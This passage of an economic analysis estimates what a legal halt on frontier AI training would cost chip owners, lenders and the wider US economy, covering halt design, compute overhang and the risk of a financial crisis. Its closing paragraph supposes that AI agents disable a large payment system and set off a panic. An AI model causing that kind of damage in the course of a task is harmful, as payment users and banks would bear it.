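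These losses fall on owners, and in a research halt customers would gain much of what owners lose. The totals also depend on what counts as AI investment. Using Gartner's figure for 2026 spending, nearly $1 trillion, instead of Goldman Sachs's would raise every total by about 30%.

### One year, three years or no end date

A chip typically earns 37% of its remaining value in the next year and 76% in the next three, so a short halt costs more per month than a long one.

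| Loss, billions of dollars | Narrow halt | Research halt | Construction halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 | 160 | 250 |
| Three years | 43 | 330 | 480 |
| No end date | 59 | 460 | 650 |

These figures assume that everyone knows when the halt will end and that earnings then return to where they would have been. If investors doubted the end date, prices would fall further at first.

Owners of installed chips would lose more in a three-year construction halt ($145 billion) than in a permanent one ($78 billion), because better chips would reach the market when the shorter halt ended.

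### Two ways to count too much

Adding the fall in share prices to the write-down of the same assets counts the loss twice. Suppose a neocloud owns $10 billion of chips and owes $6 billion, so its shares are worth $4 billion. A research halt cuts the value of the chips by $3.9 billion. The company writes them down by that amount, and its shares fall to $0.1 billion. Adding the write-down to the fall in share value gives $7.8 billion, but investors have lost only $3.9 billion.

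Share prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to existing equipment. MacCarthy and Klaus put the losses in the November 2026 market crash, which happened with no halt in force, at about $3 trillion, twice the value of all the assets in the estimate. They attribute the crash to doubts about whether AI revenue could justify the spending, and reject the popular explanation that investors feared regulation after the midterm elections.

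It is also a mistake to count canceled spending as a loss. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that planned American data centers will require $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 through 2032. If a halt stopped most of it, the companies would still have the money. Suppose a company plans to spend $1 billion on a data center that it expects to be worth $1.1 billion. If it cancels before work starts, it loses only the $100 million of expected profit.

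Some labs might even welcome the saving. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, observes that a coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure on them, though there is no public evidence that this motivated September's calls for one.

### Designing a halt to strand less

Each row below changes one feature of the halt and shows the effect on one cell of the main table. The halt has no end date unless the row gives one.

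| Design choice | Cell | Loss before, billions of dollars | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's notice | Research halt, installed chips | 254 | 159 |
| Limit phased in over three years | Research halt, installed chips | 254 | 170 |
| Inference allowed (one-year halt) | Research halt, installed chips | 243 | 95 |
| A quarter of labs' computing kept for safety research | Research halt, installed chips | 254 | 187 |
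| Chips in production exempt from the cap | Construction halt, commitments | 306 | about 70 |
| Government rents the displaced capacity | Research halt, installed chips | 254 | near 0, but taxpayers pay about 254 |
| Halt clauses that let buyers stop half the orders | Research halt, commitments | 133 | 66 |

**Advance notice** reduces losses because chips earn so much in their first years. But it also gives labs time to rush through training runs before the halt. A large lab needs only days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could finish several with even a month's notice. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might also stockpile generated training data. A government could avoid most of this by limiting training immediately and giving notice only of limits on construction. That would protect builders, but labs and the owners of research chips would get no extra time.

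**A gradual limit** gives customers time to find uses for the freed chips. In the table, research shrinks in three equal yearly steps. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quotes a Wall Street veteran who considered existing constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". But labs can keep improving their models while the limit tightens. Milder rules cost owners almost nothing but delay AI progress less. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

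Exempting inference matters more than any other choice in a research halt. Governments acting in a hurry might not be able to offer this exemption. The AI Futures Project thinks an international halt without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its accelerators temporarily, because inspectors could not yet verify what the chips were doing. If every chip stood idle for a year, the owners would lose about $243 billion instead of $95 billion. Equipment that restricts a data center to inference would avoid much of that loss, but engineers would have to develop it before the halt.

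**Exempting safety research** keeps chips in use without flooding the market. The AI Futures Project suggests a 25% share, which would occupy about a third of the capacity a research halt displaces and support the rents other chip owners can charge. But safety research brings in no revenue, so the labs would be paying to protect those owners. Regulators would also struggle to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, which is why the AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the results.

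**Capping new chips** while leaving old ones running can slow progress without idling anything. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length in this model. Under OpenAI's own projections of slower growth in computing power, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that computing power, not research labor, limits the search for better methods. A cap would slow progress less if AI systems could speed up research without more chips.

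Exempting chips already in production from the cap would save their owners about $235 billion. But it would also let supply grow for another half-year, which would raise the loss on installed chips from $78 billion to about $130 billion.

Under **public purchase**, the government would rent the computing capacity that labs had used for research, at the old price. If the price elasticity of demand is one, a research halt does not change customers' total spending, so chip owners lose what the labs used to pay. The government would therefore spend as much as it saved the owners, and customers would miss out on cheaper computing. The policy makes sense only if the public uses are worth more than what customers would have done with the chips.

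Buying abandoned sites would cost much less. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud for research that companies stop funding. Buying all the unfinished sites in the estimate at a tenth of their value would cost $27 billion.

**Halt clauses** in new contracts would set in advance what each side owes if the law bans training. A clause that only lowers the lab's payments shifts the loss to its supplier. To save resources, it must also let the supplier cancel its own orders, and so on back to the chipmaker, before anyone makes the equipment. The clause would also put a price on the risk. A supplier that saw a 5% yearly chance of a research halt that would cut its chips' value by 39% should charge about 2% of their value a year. The charge should be lower for a site that could easily switch to serving customers, which would give builders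 a reason to keep that option open.

### The compute overhang

A halt that lets companies keep adding chips strands less investment, but those chips may make AI progress faster once the halt ends. The AI Futures Project compares unused computing to "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast jump in AI capabilities if an international agreement collapsed. It proposes an arrangement in which countries could destroy each other's computing capacity, which would strand the investment in any capacity they destroyed.

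*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that initially uses half its computing to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its computing doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything.

If the lab pauses for a year at the start while its computing power keeps growing, it resumes with four times as many chips. By Gan's equations, it then does the same work in about 11 months and finishes five months late. If its computing power had not grown during the pause, it would have finished a year late. A cap on chips can therefore more than double the delay from a one-year pause.

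The overhang is not always harmful in Gan's model, which separates the danger of having a powerful AI system in use from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab later spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because the lab already has a dangerous system while it waits. Both results assume that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, the overhang could cancel the benefit of an early pause.

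In the model, the lab needs only one-eighth of its computing, instead of half, to follow its original path at the original speed after a one-year pause. Limiting the share used for research could therefore prevent the jump at less cost than idling or destroying chips, because the other chips could serve customers or safety work. Customers would still lose 4% to 13% of the value of AI services over five years under the policies Gan examines, which move a lot of computing into safety research. For chip owners, the main drawback is that research demand would stay low once the halt ended. The limit would also work only if governments could still enforce it after the halt, and the AI Futures Project's warning is about an agreement that has broken down.

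### Does waiting make a halt harder?

A common argument is that a halt becomes less feasible every year, because each new data center makes a halt more costly and gives more people a reason to oppose it.

The claim about cost is right for now, but the loss from a halt would grow as the value of installed chips rises. If the four largest builders spend a trillion dollars in 2027, the world's installed AI chips will be worth about $1 trillion in January 2028, up from $650 billion a year earlier. A research halt at that point would cost their owners about $400 billion instead of $254 billion.

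The increase could slow if chip purchases stopped growing or if research used a smaller share of computing. Chips lose value so fast that if purchases stayed at the 2027 level, the value of the installed stock would level off at about $1.9 trillion. If research's share of the world's computing fell from 29% to 21% as customers used more, the loss in 2028 would be about $287 billion, only a little more than in 2027. Buildings and power equipment last much longer, so they would keep accumulating. A one-gigawatt campus, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates costs $41 billion, adds about $14 billion of these longer-lived assets.

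The evidence on political resistance is mixed. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, and MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that support a pause in building. So construction has created opponents of the industry as well as supporters. But people who vote against a nearby data center do not necessarily support a ban on training, and a research halt would leave the existing buildings running.

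The owners' interests also differ. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta gained value on September 14, when investors thought construction might slow. Chipmakers and neoclouds have more reason to oppose a halt. 艾小智 reports that Nvidia had promised to buy $279 billion of supplies from memory makers, 134% more than three months earlier. The consultancy Capital Economics expects an investment pullback to affect equipment-supplying economies such as Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Some of the strongest resistance could therefore come from abroad.

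## Could the losses cause a wider financial crisis?

A research halt would probably slow the American economy without causing a banking crisis. The $460 billion that owners of AI equipment might lose equals about 1.4% of a year's US output. A crisis would require a larger shock to follow, such as a fall in share prices deep enough to force investors who had bought with borrowed money to sell.

### How the losses would spread

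The table shows the current size of each channel and a rough estimate of what a research halt might do in its first year. It assumes that US output is $32 trillion a year.

| Channel | Current size | Possible effect of a research halt |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending | S&P 500 shares worth about $65 trillion | $130 billion less spending |
| Construction and equipment | About $550 billion of AI investment a year in the US | $85 billion less US production |
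| Defaults | Over $1.1 trillion of public debt, plus private loans | Lenders lose $165–330 billion |
| Large US banks | Close to $1 trillion of exposure | $50 billion lost if 5% goes bad |
| Forced selling | Highest hedge-fund leverage since records began in 2013 | Unknown |

The first estimate uses a 2021 study by the economists Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, who compared American counties with different amounts of stock wealth and found that people cut their spending by about 3 cents a year for each dollar they lose on shares. Suppose a research halt lowered the market by 10%, as it would if companies making up a sixth of the market lost 60% of their value and the rest held steady. If American households own two-thirds of the shares, directly or through pensions and funds, they would lose $4.3 trillion and spend $130 billion less a year, or 0.4% of output. A 30% fall would cut output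 by 1.2%.

Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) attributes that growth to stock gains and considers the economy vulnerable to a collapse in AI shares.

### AI's contribution to growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, and investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put AI's share of growth at about a third. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

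These figures can make the economy look more dependent on AI investment than it is. When an American company buys a $3 million rack from Taiwan, investment rises by $3 million, but so do imports, which the growth statistics subtract because another country produced them. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, finds that the two roughly canceled out in the third quarter. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs American workers.

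A halt would therefore cut American production by much less than it cut American investment. Goldman Sachs estimates AI capital expenditure at $765 billion in 2026. The United States has received 72% of AI computing power, and the same share of this spending would be about $550 billion. If a research halt reduced that by 44%, in line with chip orders, investment would fall by $242 billion. If all the servers came from abroad, American production would fall by only the 35% of this amount not spent on servers, or $85 billion. On the same assumption, a construction halt that stopped all the spending would reduce production by $193 billion, or 0.6% of output.

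Some of the workers and money would be put to other uses. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that data centers have crowded out home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Baker describes businesses that cannot find construction workers. He also says most economists blame AI spending for most of the one-percentage-point rise in ten-year Treasury yields over the past year, though he is not sure he agrees. If those economists are right, a halt would lower mortgage rates. But home building would take months to respond, and data-center contractors could lose their jobs within weeks.

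Together, the two effects would reduce first-year output by about 0.7% if a research halt lowers share prices by 10%, and by 1.8% if a construction halt lowers them by 30%. People who lose income also spend less, which might raise these losses by half, to 1.0% and 2.7%. If the economy would grow by 2% without the AI boom, it would still grow by 1% in the milder case but shrink by 0.7% in the harsher one. Falling share prices account for two-thirds of the direct loss in the harsher case, so investors' reactions matter more than the amount of construction canceled.

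### Lenders, banks and forced sales

About 40% of AI borrowing in 2026 went to hyperscalers, which could repay it in a halt. If hyperscalers owe the same share of all the public debt, other borrowers owe about $660 billion. If half of that defaulted and lenders recovered half of the defaulted amount, they would lose $165 billion. If the other borrowers also owed $660 billion in private loans, the same loss rate would bring the total to $330 billion. This estimate is pessimistic because lenders would bear most of the owners' estimated $460 billion loss, even though shareholders lose their money first. In 2009, when the US economy was less than half its present size, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected lenders and investors to lose $2.7 trillion on American loans and securities.

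Large banks look able to absorb their share of the losses. The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test modeled 22 of them in a hypothetical recession in which share prices fell by 50%, house prices by 33% and output by 7.8%. Their projected losses were about $550 billion, 11 times the $50 billion in the table, and their capital fell from 13.4% to 11.6% of risk-weighted assets, well above the basic minimum of 4.5%. However, the test covered only banks and did not model one industry's borrowers all failing together.

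Other lenders hold much of the riskier debt. Lichtenberg lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (investment funds that lend to smaller firms). According to Yicai, the Fed reported in November that share prices of business development companies had fallen and that funds were limiting withdrawals as investors took out more than they put in. Such limits keep funds from rushing to sell loans, but investors who need cash may sell other assets instead.

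Many direct-lending funds have also promised companies credit on demand. If a halt frightened lenders, borrowers could draw on that credit just as the funds ran short of cash, as Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the IMF warn in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. They add that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so many could sell at the same time.

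Borrowed money makes such sales larger. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 billion of its own and borrows $40 billion to buy $50 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, it has $45 billion of shares but $5 billion of its own money. To restore its original five-to-one ratio of shares to its own money, it must sell $20 billion of shares, which pushes prices down for everyone else. Yicai reports that the leverage the Fed measured is concentrated in a small number of hedge funds.

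Circular deals, in which a supplier invests in its own customer, could add to the fall. Vamvakidis and Wu examined 14 such deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a halt cast doubt on a lab's promises, the equity, the debt and the promised revenue would all lose value at once, and investors could react to each loss as separate bad news.

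### What official bodies have modeled

Most official bodies have warned about an AI-led market fall in general terms, but few have published numbers. No official scenario seems to cover a legal halt on training.

The IMF has estimated that a sharp reassessment of AI profits could cut world growth by about 0.4 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. Gita Gopinath, who had recently left as the IMF's second-in-command, published a much larger estimate in The Economist in October 2025, based on share prices falling as far as they did after 2000.

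| Scenario | Assumed shock | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, early 2026 | AI profits disappoint and markets correct | World growth about 0.4 points lower |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Dot-com-sized crash costs US households over $20 trillion | US growth about 2 points lower, before any fall in investment |
| Federal Reserve stress test, 2025 | US shares fall 50%, output falls 7.8% | Large banks lose $550 billion but stay above minimum capital |
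| IMF stress test, October 2026 | The IMF's adverse scenario for global banks | Banks with 22% of global bank assets fall below capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier |

Gopinath's estimate fits the 3-cent rule, since a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or about 2% of output. It differs from the IMF's figure largely because the two are based on different assumed falls in share prices. The two bank tests also give conflicting results, partly because the IMF's test covers weaker banks outside the United States.

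The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had grown. Its June 2026 stress scenario nevertheless assumed a breakdown in world trade, causing a surge in inflation and a steep fall in British output (Lyon, 2026, *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*). By October 2026 it was considering a separate test for AI, according to *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026).

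In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and found that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)). That sum is the most the companies might have to pay, and they would receive chips, power and buildings for much of it.

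Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey came closest to describing a halt. He named three dangers, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026): markets could overvalue AI's returns, profits could arrive late, and public trust could weaken. Weaker public trust is the most likely of the three to lead to a ban.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements were less worried in January 2026. They found that, relative to the economy, the AI boom was about as large as the American shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. But the four largest builders have since increased their capital expenditure by more than three-quarters, so that comparison is out of date.

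The Federal Reserve describes the banking system as sound, but Fed governor Michael Barr said that opaque financing can make selloffs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides", Lichtenberg reports. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said in November that falling share prices could lead to a slowdown and "a more notable rise in unemployment" (Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Fed staff have started to work through scenarios for AI, including one in which it falls short of expectations.

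### The telecom bust of 2000–2002

The Fed compares the data-center boom with the building of telephone and internet networks in the 1990s. In the five years after Congress opened the industry to competition in 1996, telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, or about 1% of US output a year, and borrowed most of it. They expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. When the bust came, less than 5% of the new fiber-optic cable was in use.

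In July 2002 the industry's main regulator, Michael Powell, told the Senate that telecom companies had lost about $2 trillion of market value and nearly 500,000 jobs, and that they owed nearly $1 trillion. WorldCom had just filed the largest bankruptcy in American history up to that point. Most of its bondholders received about 36 cents on the dollar, and many creditors of smaller networks got closer to 20 cents. Global Crossing, which had listed $22.4 billion of assets, sold a 61.5% stake for $250 million.

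The wider damage was limited. The S&P 500 fell by 49% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the recession lasted only from March to November 2001, and output fell by about 0.3%. Unemployment kept rising until it reached 6.3% in 2003. Few banks failed, because bond funds, insurers and shareholders had taken most of the losses. The Federal Reserve also cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and cheap mortgages kept people buying houses.

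| | Telecom | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly US investment | About 1% of output | About 1.7% of output |
| Debt | Nearly $1 trillion, or 9% of output | Over $1.1 trillion, or 3.4% of output, plus private loans |
| Main builders | Established carriers and heavily indebted newcomers | Mostly companies with large profits |
| Use of the equipment | Very little of the fiber | Most chips busy |
| How the equipment ages | Fiber lasts for decades | Chips lose about 30% of their value a year |

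The Fed thinks AI investment could soon outpace the telecom boom; on the rough figures above, it already has. AI debt is still smaller relative to the economy than telecom debt was. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the hyperscalers' strong cash flow limited their need to borrow until this year. But debt tied to advanced computing made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023 (Lichtenberg). Many savers now own some of this debt through ordinary bond funds.

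Fiber had one great advantage over chips, which was that companies could upgrade it after laying it. Engineers learned to send many colors of light through the same strand, so replacing the equipment at each end could multiply an old cable's capacity. This made the glut worse at first, but it later gave the surviving companies a cheap network, which carried the online video services that began around 2005. Chips bought in 2026 would be nearly worthless after sitting unused for that long, so any similar legacy from AI investment would consist mainly of buildings, power stations and grid connections.

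Telecom companies failed in the bust because customers didn't need their networks, but a halt on frontier training would come while customers were still paying for AI. Much of the equipment could therefore keep earning money.

### How a halt differs from an ordinary bust

Because a halt has a known cause and written rules, investors can see which uses remain lawful and estimate what the assets will earn. That is harder in a market bust, when investors learn that they were wrong about demand and nobody knows where prices will settle. A halt loses this advantage if the law is vague or if investors expect it to tighten.

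The government would also choose the date of the halt, so it could arrange emergency lending to banks beforehand and announce the two together on a Sunday evening. It could also act in stages, limiting training first and construction later. Each stage would give investors a reason to sell before the next one, but borrowers can survive a slow fall in prices more easily than a sudden one because they have time to raise money.

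Central banks can calm credit markets largely by promising to buy debt. In March 2020, when the pandemic froze lending to companies, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Markets recovered within weeks, although the Fed eventually bought only about $14 billion. Such support helps sound borrowers who can't find a lender, but it wouldn't generate rental income from idle chips, so companies that depended on growth would still fail.

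If inflation stayed high, the Fed would have less room to cut rates than it had in 2001. Inflation accelerated in October 2026, and Rugaber reports that many of Warsh's colleagues signaled support for further rate increases. But a halt would remove one source of that inflation. Baker notes that prices for computers and related equipment were rising at an annual rate of 13.1%, and many Fed officials also blame data-center construction for broader price increases. Governments have a harder problem because high debts leave them much less room to support the economy after a shock (Vamvakidis and Wu).

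A halt's main disadvantage is that it would hit every lab on the same day. Suppose an insurer makes 20 loans, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year, so it expects one default a year. If the borrowers fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of five or more defaults is about 0.3%. But if they would default only in a halt, and a halt has a 5% chance of happening that year, the insurer has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of seeing all 20 borrowers default. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the second could ruin an insurer that has prepared for the first.

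Two Chinese policies help separate the effect of a sudden legal shock from the effect of debt. In July 2021 China banned companies from profiting from tutoring children in school subjects. On the day the news leaked, shares in two of the largest firms, TAL Education and New Oriental, fell 71% and 54%. New Oriental later dismissed 60,000 people. No financial crisis followed, because the industry was small and had little debt.

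In August 2020 Chinese regulators limited borrowing by property developers. Evergrande, which had more than $300 billion of liabilities, defaulted the following year, and the property slump held back the economy for years. Property and the industries that depended on it had made up about a quarter of China's output. The borrowing limits were milder than the crackdown on tutoring, but they did far more damage because they hit a large industry that had borrowed heavily. American AI investment, at 1.7% of output, is much closer in size to Chinese tutoring than to Chinese property, but the same is not true of the value of AI shares.

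### Would it become a crisis?

Those who expect a crisis can point out that share prices are high, hedge funds have borrowed heavily, and nobody has a full account of private loans to AI companies. In 2007 people also thought losses on risky American mortgages were small enough to contain. The trouble spread because lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad loans and stopped lending to all of them. In a Fed survey of 23 market participants in September and October 2026, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring, though many had high share prices or cyberattacks in mind.

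Banks differ most from 2007, when they had much less capital and relied on short-term loans that lenders could withdraw overnight. Yicai reports that banks' capital is now close to its historical high and that fewer banks depend on such loans. Insurers and pension funds pay out over decades, so most can wait for prices to recover.

AI shares lost about $3 trillion in November, a little under half of the $6.5 trillion that shareholders would lose if a research halt lowered the market by 10%. On November 26, the Bank of England reported that repeated swings in expectations for AI companies, along with rising bond yields, had shaken some markets but spillovers had been limited. This is only mildly encouraging about a halt, because in November construction continued and the labs could still raise money.

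A research halt with clear rules would therefore most likely cause a slowdown, with heavy losses for some funds and their investors. A sudden halt to construction would more likely than not cause a recession, because it would end the building boom just as share prices fell. Either halt would lead to a crisis like that of 2008 only if losses at hedge funds and private lenders reached the banks faster than central banks could respond.

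The risk would be greatest if governments imposed the halt after an accident that had already damaged the financial system. The IMF lists an AI-led market fall, rising government bond yields and cyberattacks as its three main concerns. Each need not threaten stability on its own, but weaknesses in the financial system could turn them into a systemic problem (耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*). If AI agents disabled a large payment system and governments responded by stopping all training the next morning, banks would face a rush for cash while some customers couldn't make payments. A central bank can lend freely in a panic, but the payment outage could keep the money from reaching the people who need it.
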